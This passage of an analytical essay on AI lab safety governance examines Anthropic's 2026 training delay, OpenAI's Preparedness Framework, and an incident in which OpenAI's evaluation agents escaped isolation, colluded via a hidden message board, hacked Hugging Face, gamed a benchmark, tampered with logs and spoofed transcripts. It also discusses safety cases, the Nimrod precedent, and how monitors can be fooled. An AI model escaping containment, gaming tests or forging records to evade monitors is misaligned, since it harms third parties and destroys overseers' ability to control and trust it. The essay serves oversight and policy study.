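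Anthropic's delay did not cause that result. A model released on 18 November had almost certainly begun training long before Anthropic delayed its own training run. The delay should affect competition in 2027, when the next Claude model comes out later than it otherwise would have. Customers who need the best coding model might move to Google in the meantime, but they could have done so in November even if Anthropic had started on time.

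The delay also looks smaller beside Anthropic's current speed. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would achieve in the other 46 weeks of the year what would have taken 92 weeks at the earlier pace. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, and the low end would still yield about 60 weeks' worth. Smaller projects also continued during the delay, so on these figures Anthropic was still progressing faster than the year before.

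Investors learned of the delay before the public did, from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its share offering. The company said it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Tech Trenches found this among the risk factors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow the company's gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that its income depends on keeping up with other developers' models, so a safety team that delays a training run also delays future sales.

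The blog treats the repetition as marketing, with Anthropic presenting the same delay to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership. But the prospectus supports Amodei's account. A company can face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did delay the run. It also made the decision before its shares went on sale, when it had good reason to look as competitive as possible. The prospectus mentions only the theft of weights, whereas Amodei's essay adds alignment. Protecting weights reduces the risk of misuse and guards the company's most valuable property, so investors had less reason to object.

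Investors don't seem to have objected much. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the offering, the largest on record, and its shares began trading on 19 November. They rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's second essay, but that is weak evidence that the market approved of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day. Mynavi News connects this with Amodei's remark that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, using Claude to write it faster. He had mentioned the replacement as a security measure, but investors apparently saw a threat to companies that sell software.

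There is little evidence of how customers felt about the slowdown, perhaps because they saw little of it. They may have gone without new features in August and some models that Anthropic held back, but Opus 5.5 arrived in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The Tech Trenches author, who uses Claude every day, complains instead that for most of the year he avoided the newest model because it followed instructions badly. A few more weeks of work before a launch might be an improvement for a customer like him.

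Anthropic may have lost more through an earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay began in the same month as version 3.0. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with sometimes making substantial sacrifices but finds other choices deeply disappointing.

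Axios reported on 24 November, five days after the shares began trading, that some employees feared commercial interests would prevail. Their fear isn't evidence that this had already happened, and Anthropic's autumn decisions are mixed evidence. January should be more informative, because another delay would be expensive if the company is behind Google by then and its security work is unfinished. Outsiders will have trouble telling whether Anthropic meets its own standard or relaxes it because, as Tech Trenches points out, the company alone decides when the work is good enough.

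### Slowing down without a rule

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It then paused some of its training in the summer and postponed a larger run in the autumn, so it did not need the old rule to slow down. Executives who are worried enough, or who fear another public incident, can slow training without such a rule.

That doesn't make the rule useless. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have stopped earlier, for longer, or in exactly the same way. It might also have decided that its safeguards were adequate and continued. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible worry that one had occurred prompted the November delay, and he describes the company as choosing a higher standard. A pledge that applied only when safeguards fell below a set level may not have required this delay.

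The larger difference is who can start a pause. Without a written threshold to invoke, a safety researcher has to persuade Amodei or the people around him. They seemed willing to listen in 2026, but her influence now depends on who holds those jobs and how much a delay would hurt the company that month. The 14-day wait and the review of new algorithms might restore some of her lost influence if Anthropic makes them permanent and lets safety staff enforce them.

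The effect on risk is also hard to see from outside. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Each fix may close a route that a thief or an escaped model could have used, but the total doesn't show how many issues were serious, how many similar ones remain, or whether the dangerous ones were among those that AI tools find easily. Having outside experts try to steal a model's weights before and after the fixes would reveal more than the total does.

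Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. One of his five principles for legislation would let a government agency block the training or use of models that pass a capability threshold but lack matching safeguards. This is close to the rule Anthropic dropped, except that it would apply to every leading developer and Anthropic could not rewrite it. It would also address the company's February objection, because its American competitors would have to stop under the same conditions.

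A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Washington, which leaked in October, was narrower. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Amodei has said nothing to suggest that the training run he postponed in November would have met that test.

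## OpenAI's safety reports and the Hugging Face breach

Anthropic slowed its research in 2026 though no rule required it to. OpenAI had such a rule in its Preparedness Framework. It also had a group that reviewed its models, and it published a safety report for each major launch. OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face in July. The breach is a good test of how far the framework and the reports governed what happened inside the company.

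### What the documents covered

The April 2025 version of the framework focuses on three capabilities, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Less well-understood dangers go on a second list, for research. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives three examples: autonomous replication (a model copying itself without help), sandbagging (a model hiding its abilities during a test) and bypassing safety mechanisms.

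OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds apply to the tracked capabilities, and the company was still working out how to test for the dangers on the research list. The July attack involved both lists, because the agents' skill at hacking was a tracked capability and their readiness to get around the company's controls belonged on the research list.

The framework also covered some stages of a model's life better than others. According to the critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold for hacking needs security controls, safeguards against misuse before release and, "probably", safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Testing a model doesn't clearly count as either release or large-scale internal use. The review also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards that the Critical threshold requires during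 development.

The Critical rule can apply to an unfinished model. OpenAI applied it to Astra in August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI learns which safeguards a model needs by testing it without some of them. ExploitGym, the test behind the July breach, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work, because they would make the model look less capable than it is. The model therefore had fewer protections while OpenAI was still finding out what it could do.

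System cards come later still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked capability and its reasons for release, but only for "major deployments". The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it needed no system card. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was part of the GPT-5.6 launch that same week. A system card can describe a released model accurately and still leave readers unaware of a more dangerous one inside the company.

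OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also describes the Safety Advisory Group's work mainly in terms of releases, so the group might never review a research model with no launch date.

### What the framework's grade measured

Seven months before the breach, Stelling and colleagues ranked OpenAI's framework second among twelve developers' frameworks. They worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, and took their 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard.

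The criteria fall into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important within each area, but the four areas counted equally. OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35% in the four areas, for a total of 33%. Anthropic came first with 34%, for a version of its policy that still contained the pledge to pause, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

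OpenAI's highest scores were for two committees, with 90% each for the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It got 0% for both a risk committee of managers and internal audit. It got 50% on whether anyone can challenge management, partly because OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the advisory group.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, and that a company may do more or less than it publishes. A committee that meets every week and one that never meets would get the same mark if their frameworks described them in the same words. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

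Another of OpenAI's high marks, 90% for its methods of drawing out everything a model can do in a test, looks odd after July. Those methods are valuable for measuring danger, but OpenAI's staff were running a test of that kind when the agents escaped. The study was more accurate about what was missing. Measures against loss of control were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median mark of 6% and a high of 30%, which went to OpenAI. The researchers also noticed that an earlier version of OpenAI's framework had included a dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk, which later disappeared from the text.

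The two developers with the highest grades both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had taken unauthorised actions outside the company. A high grade therefore did not guarantee that a developer would avoid such incidents. This doesn't show that good frameworks are useless, since both companies also build some of the most capable models and may look harder for incidents.

### What the agents did, and who noticed

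The incident began with ExploitGym, a test that the agents often could not pass. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service, reached the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 10 and 13 July they used login credentials that other people had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on dozens of its servers and copy four private code repositories. Most had already found the answer to their task by cheating, but they carried on because they believed the scoring would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so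 the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that people at the company had several earlier chances to see that something was wrong.

| 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The significance was still not apparent to the leaders of incident response in early July |
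| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service | They took it offline and made repairs; hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
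| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | They investigated, stopped the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer, asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from agents that had turned to its own network, and at first nobody connected the two events. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison reconstructs what happened next from a conference talk by OpenAI. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's responders had found those credentials themselves, so they would probably have traced the attack eventually, but by then it had been over for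 a week.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its main training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The agents left many signs that a monitor could have detected. For example, one wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" but continued. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

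That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this behaviour after it knew what had happened, and the next incident may look different. An alert also has to lead to a decision. On 27 June a tool worked and responders correctly traced the problem to an evaluation, but the run continued.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings in a post of the same name. About 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours they had worked out how to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheat, including by trying to tamper with logs.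 noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that around 700 joined the attack and that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Such transcripts could also fool a monitor that relies on them.

The investigators could say much less about the staff. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. That period begins on the day the evaluations resumed, after the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June and the repairs of 5 July. OpenAI's own report is the main public source on those earlier decisions, and in it the company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

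### A safety lead's criticism

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before he left the company. In October 2026 he published an essay criticising OpenAI, and he told NPR that its "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He objects that OpenAI relies on trial and error and lacks outside expertise.

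Robinson described safety staff as working by trial and error. He did not accuse them of box-ticking, though he was in a good position to do so because the reports were his job. Staff who work by trial and error can test a model honestly and describe the results accurately, yet still discover a danger only when it causes damage. The repairs of early July fit his description, since the agents found another way out within days. Many software companies improve their products this way, and it works well when a failure does little damage and harms only the company itself, but the July failure harmed Hugging Face.

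Outside expertise might have helped on 5 July. The responders treated the outage mainly as a security problem and asked how the agents had got in. An experienced accident investigator might also have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating, and kept the tests off until someone could explain the cooperation.

Robinson is only one source, and he left unhappy. His experience was also with launches, and the model that did most of the damage was never going to be launched. Still, he helped produce the documents, and better documents alone would not address his criticism.

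### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI had said that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during those tests and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

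Bonta writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but the number is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's technical report, which attributes the July breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

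Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, while OpenAI's report attributes the discovery to the company's own alert of 19 July. The alert did reveal that agents were misbehaving, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to confirm what they had done elsewhere.

No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. He also pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic's incidents support his point about how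 common the problem is, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, which depends on what OpenAI promised and what its staff knew.

The state's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on general laws that predate AI regulation. California's AI law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A test of an unreleased model would be a difficult first case, especially if the framework barely covered such tests.

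Under the claims Bonta did bring, he seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the total would be only $400,000, though the court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how it works. Such an order could strengthen safety staff more than a fine would, because executives could not rewrite it.

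### Narrow rules, broken rules or too little power

Overly narrow rules explain much of what happened. The prototype needed no system card, the framework's clearest duties began at deployment, and OpenAI treated the agents' habit of evading controls as a research subject, with no threshold of its own. Staff could have completed every required document and still left these evaluations without monitors, which would be a case of means–ends decoupling.

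But the framework may have required more than OpenAI did. The company wrote afterwards that its agents had found unknown flaws and successfully attacked "hardened production environments" without human direction, which is close to its own definition of the Critical threshold for hacking. If the prototype had reached that level by early July, the framework required safeguards during development, and OpenAI broke its own rule. OpenAI could reply that no agent could have done this alone, and that nobody knew hundreds of them could do it together until they did.

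OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and it now says it is strengthening both the plan and "how we put it into practice". That wording also suggests that staff had not fully followed the plan, but it doesn't show which instruction anyone ignored. To prove its allegation, California would have to identify a policy and show that staff disregarded it.

The evidence that safety staff lacked power is weaker than it first appears. On 5 July responders found the problem and took a shared research service offline the same day, which shows they could interrupt other people's work. On 27 June the on-call staff advised against stopping the run, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe an executive overruling them.

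They seem to have lacked information and clear responsibility. In May one team saw what the agents were doing, but more than a month later the leaders who handled the July outage had not learned how significant it was. After the breach OpenAI promised to clarify who could pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, which implies that this had been unclear. A safety researcher who wanted the tests to stay off on 7 July might have had no obvious person to ask. According to the Financial Times, preparedness work was split among several specialists at the end of July, which could make such gaps more likely.

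Narrow rules and unclear responsibility together best explain the breach, based on the published evidence. There is little sign that safety staff neglected containment to write reports. The reports may still have affected which models they examined, because a team that organises its year around launches will tend to focus on the models about to launch.

The internal record of 27 June could change this judgement. It should show who gave the advice, whether they consulted anyone who worked on alignment, and whether a colleague who disagreed could have stopped the run. Bonta's lawsuit may be the most likely way for the record to become public.

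## Safety cases as a condition of training, and the Nimrod precedent

When OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation on 27 June 2026, on-call staff advised that they did not have to stop it. The run could continue by default, and anyone who wanted to end it would have needed a strong argument. A safety case reverses that burden by requiring the developer to argue that a system is safe enough before going ahead. In September OpenAI proposed using safety cases for frontier reinforcement learning. Other industries have used them for decades, with some bad failures. In 2006 a Nimrod aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) exploded in mid-air, killing 14 people, about 18 months after its safety case was finished.

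### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The *objective* is the level of safety the developer has to show, for example that the chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million a year. The *scope* sets out which system the case covers, in what setting and with which safeguards. The *arguments* are a hierarchy of claims, in which smaller claims together imply the top claim that the system meets the objective. The *evidence*, such as test results, supports the smallest claims.

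The top claim in a safety case has to be about an outcome. A developer must show that it ran every test in its safety framework and explain why passing those tests makes serious harm unlikely. A record of compliance can supply some of the evidence, but it can't replace that explanation.

Reviewers look for *defeaters*, doubts that would undermine a claim if they proved right. The claim may be false, or the evidence for it may be unreliable. Reviewers can more easily overlook a third problem, which is that the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim. For example, a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test.

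Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that companies were following design rules without examining their systems as a whole. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases, though most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say safety cases can give a false sense of assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, so OpenAI is extending the method by applying it to models still in training.

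### A safety case for one training run

Suppose a company wants to continue reinforcement learning on a coding model for three more weeks. The top claim in its safety case is that the model is very unlikely to cause serious harm outside the company in that time. The claim applies to this model in a cluster with no internet access and with the current monitors running. The details and numbers here are invented.

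| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try to escape | Staff repaired the tasks that rewarded cheating, and the model rarely tried to escape in tests | The model may recognise tests and behave better in them |
| If it tries, the isolation will hold | Other strong models attacked the environment for two weeks and never reached the internet | The model may become a better hacker than the ones that attacked the environment |
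| If the isolation fails, staff will stop the run before serious harm occurs | In drills, monitors detected 19 of 20 staged escapes | Real escapes may not resemble the staged ones |

Suppose the company puts the chance of an escape attempt at 1 in 100, the chance that the isolation then fails at 1 in 50, and the chance that the monitors miss the escape at 1 in 20. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 risk of an undetected escape. But the monitors' 1 in 20 figure comes from staged escapes. If a model skilled enough to break the isolation can also forge the records the monitors read, the monitors will miss nearly every real escape, and the risk rises to about 1 in 5,000. A reviewer who checked each row separately could miss this twentyfold difference. Such forgery is plausible, since investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that agents had spoofed some of the transcripts the investigators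 examined.

A safety case also needs an expiry condition. For example, the company might declare the case valid only until the model's score on a hacking test rises by a tenth. After that, the team has to stop training and write a new case.

### Who writes, reviews and rejects

OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September, during the halt that followed a model's escape to the internet. OpenAI doubts it can make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. It is working on a framework to turn the guidelines into formal practice.

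The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Staff should repair flawed training environments, check whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a set deadline, the affected run should pause automatically. That rule alone would probably not have stopped the run of 27 June, because responders did deal with the alert in that case.

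OpenAI appears to expect the team that trains the model to write the safety case, since that team must answer objections to the case. Another employee looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and presents both in a *dissent report*. Senior leaders, including a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run.

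The senior research leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that this should count in their performance reviews. They should also be able to trace where the company has used a misaligned model's output, for instance to grade another model, so they can undo its influence. Oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check it.

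The vetoes are stronger than the advisory role safety staff had before, but the reviewers are close colleagues. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, reports to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research who could be the research reviewer for the same run. Jain might then have to reject a run that her manager wants to approve. It is unclear whether Altman could overrule a veto. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz proposes giving vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff as well, so that they aren't all held by people at one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even when the safeguards stop it.

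No leader is publicly known to have used this veto to refuse a run. The halt in September followed an escape and began before OpenAI published the guidelines. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that month because, Jain told the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to push ahead on tasks without permission. But that decision concerned a release rather than a training run, and OpenAI hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. The restart of training in early October would have been the first obvious occasion for a safety case, though it is unclear whether anyone wrote one.

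By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced and said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. Frontier models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep attacking the containment, including by trying to contact agents that are supposed to be isolated from them. Alignment and system-level controls become more important once the model has wider access.

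Reviews between stages would not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents were still in the research stage. A safety case for each training run would fill part of that gap, and would fill more of it if OpenAI also required one for risky evaluations. The Safety Advisory Group's role is less certain, because OpenAI writes that the group "may" review its decisions, which leaves open who decides when the group reviews them.

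### An approval that training has to wait for

Safety staff should gain standing if training can't continue without their approval. Glaese described a similar dependence in August, when OpenAI was rebuilding its research environments. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she said that people could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements. Under the September guidelines, a single veto is enough, so a research team can't get around Jain by persuading the chief scientist. In Hickson and colleagues' terms, the approval is central to the research unit's work and hard to obtain from anyone else.

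The burden of proof also helps safety staff when the evidence is inconclusive, as with OpenAI's 30-minute alarm procedure. The training team has to show that a worry is unfounded or that the safeguards can handle it.

But the same rule gives safety staff work to produce on a deadline. Even if the training team writes the case, much of the evidence about containment and monitoring will come from safety and security staff, and research leaders whose run is on hold will want to know when it will be ready. Jain will then be judging work that her own teams helped produce, and a veto could mean telling them that weeks of it were inadequate. Over time, a safety team may come to see its job as getting runs approved.

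OpenAI's pace makes this more likely. It shipped more than 20 model updates in the year to February 2026. If each had needed a new safety case, staff would have had to write one every two or three weeks. They could save time by reusing the previous argument, and most of it might still be true.

The performance reviews could encourage or discourage an honest safety case. A research leader who expects blame for an incident has a reason to want one, but serious incidents are rare, and her managers see a delayed run immediately. The dissent report is the best protection against routine approval, provided its author's promotion doesn't depend on the people whose run is waiting.

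### The Nimrod's safety case

The RAF's Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* gives the most likely cause as fuel that overflowed from a tank and ignited on a hot pipe, and lists design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 that contributed. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression.

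Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry and published its findings in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*. He concluded that those writing the aircraft's safety case had missed the best chance to prevent the accident. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. In a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books), he called the work "a lamentable job from start to finish".

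The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave simplifies this by saying that the ministry outsourced the whole case to the manufacturer. He adds that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, took part, and that very few people there knew the case existed.

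Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. As a result, they looked for paperwork to confirm that belief instead of looking for hazards. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were evidence against the assumption, but they had raised no alarm.

The people at a PowerPoint presentation accepted the Nimrod safety case as complete and signed it off, although 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, had not been closed off or properly mitigated. Enough had been identified by then to show that work remained.

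Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants wrote them at great length, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. Some firms had secretaries prepare the documents. A witness at Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London made a similar complaint about the railways, saying that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice.

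Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He proposed renaming them Risk Cases, to stop authors from starting from the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Each type of aircraft would have one case for its whole life, backed by a single list of risks and owned by the regulator. The services and the regulator would write the case themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He wanted it to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger. He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, researchers at the University of York, that authors should argue that the risks are under control and point out where they still need to act, because no system is absolutely safe.

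### How far the comparison holds

OpenAI's plan avoids some of the faults of the Nimrod safety case. The people who train the model appear to write its safety case, and they should know the system well. But the plan could still leave out the engineers who run the clusters and answer alarms at night, whose role resembles that of the ground crew at Kinloss. In May 2026 one OpenAI team already knew that agents were using a forbidden message board. Without that team's input, someone writing a safety case could have claimed in good faith that the agents were isolated.

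Having an independent adviser didn't save the Nimrod. OpenAI's dissent report is a more promising check because its author has explicit instructions to look for faults. The company also has outside assessors and describes their work as complementing its safety cases, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

After the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff had little reason to believe that their models were safe anyway, but they may hold a different assumption. Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks OpenAI takes it as given that its reinforcement learning must go ahead, and then tries to minimise incidents. Reviewers who share that belief will look for a way to approve each run, much as the Nimrod's engineers looked for confirmation that the aircraft was safe. A long series of runs without an incident could also lead staff to assume again that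 the models are safe.

OpenAI's reviewers will also face unresolved risks. Some doubts in the invented case, such as whether a model recognises when it is being tested, may remain for years, and a rule against approving any case with an open risk would end frontier training. The ministry mistakenly treated a case with open hazards as finished. OpenAI could avoid repeating that mistake by recording who accepted each remaining risk and why. The veto already makes three or more named leaders responsible for an approval, which makes responsibility harder to avoid than when a case is presented to a room.

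The Nimrod documents also fell out of use once the ministry had accepted them. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run as soon as someone discovers a flaw that might invalidate a case. Staff can follow such a plan only if they know which cases depend on the flawed safeguard, so a short document would be more useful than a thorough one they can't search quickly.

In other ways the precedent is a poor guide. The Nimrod fleet was already in service and kept flying while its safety case was prepared. The people preparing it could not ground an aircraft by asking for more time. OpenAI's reviewers should be able to delay a training run that way if it hasn't started. The guidelines also cover continuing a run, but reviewers may have less power over a run already under way because idle chips are expensive.

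The Nimrod's danger was also physical and fixed in place. Haddon-Cave was confident that competent engineers would have found it, since the fuel and the hot pipe had been close together for decades. A careful safety case would have saved XV230. A model, by contrast, changes throughout training, and a capable one may hide the behaviour its examiners are looking for, so even a careful safety case for a training run could be wrong in ways that no reviewer could have discovered beforehand.

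OpenAI's staff may have only weeks to write a safety case, whereas the Nimrod safety case took almost four years and produced a great deal of paperwork. David Robinson, OpenAI's former safety lead, wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with several layers of protection and "careful, time-consuming planning", according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Haddon-Cave's advice to keep documents short could be misused here, because a thin safety case may result from clear thinking or from a deadline, and only someone who knows the system well can tell which.

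## Outside assessors and audit laws

Outsiders can judge a safety case only if the company lets them examine the system the case describes. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each had one researcher inside OpenAI to test the system that monitors its AI agents. The company was still making repairs after the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the researchers it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards.

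This review was much more than a paperwork exercise because it gave OpenAI's safety staff a list of faults to repair. It also tested whether an agent could fool a monitor, which measured work that managers normally can't see. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that staff would otherwise neglect such work.

The public learned much less from the exercise. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted. They also had not verified the patches. The exercise probably improved OpenAI's monitoring, but outsiders must rely on the company's account of how much.

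### What an outsider can check

An outsider can check whether a company followed its own policy, whether the policy is adequate, or whether risk has fallen. The answers can differ even for a single rule, such as OpenAI's 30-minute alarm procedure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 alarms go off in a year and staff follow the rule 49 times. A compliance auditor will report a compliance rate of 98%. An auditor checking adequacy will ask whether the monitors cover every dangerous run, and how much damage a model could do in half an hour. To learn whether risk fell, someone would have to stage escapes before and after OpenAI introduced the rule. If staff stopped 8 of 20 staged escapes before and 9 of 20 after, the rule barely reduced the risk.

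Safety staff will prepare for whichever check they expect. They will probably fill gaps in the records before a compliance audit, whereas staged escapes give them a reason to improve the monitors. Compliance audits are still worth having, because executives can more easily override a safety lead's right to stop a run if no outsider checks whether they respected it.

Auditors need to check whether a risk report is adequate as well as whether it was published. Anthropic published one in February. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part about AI speeding up AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions.

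### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
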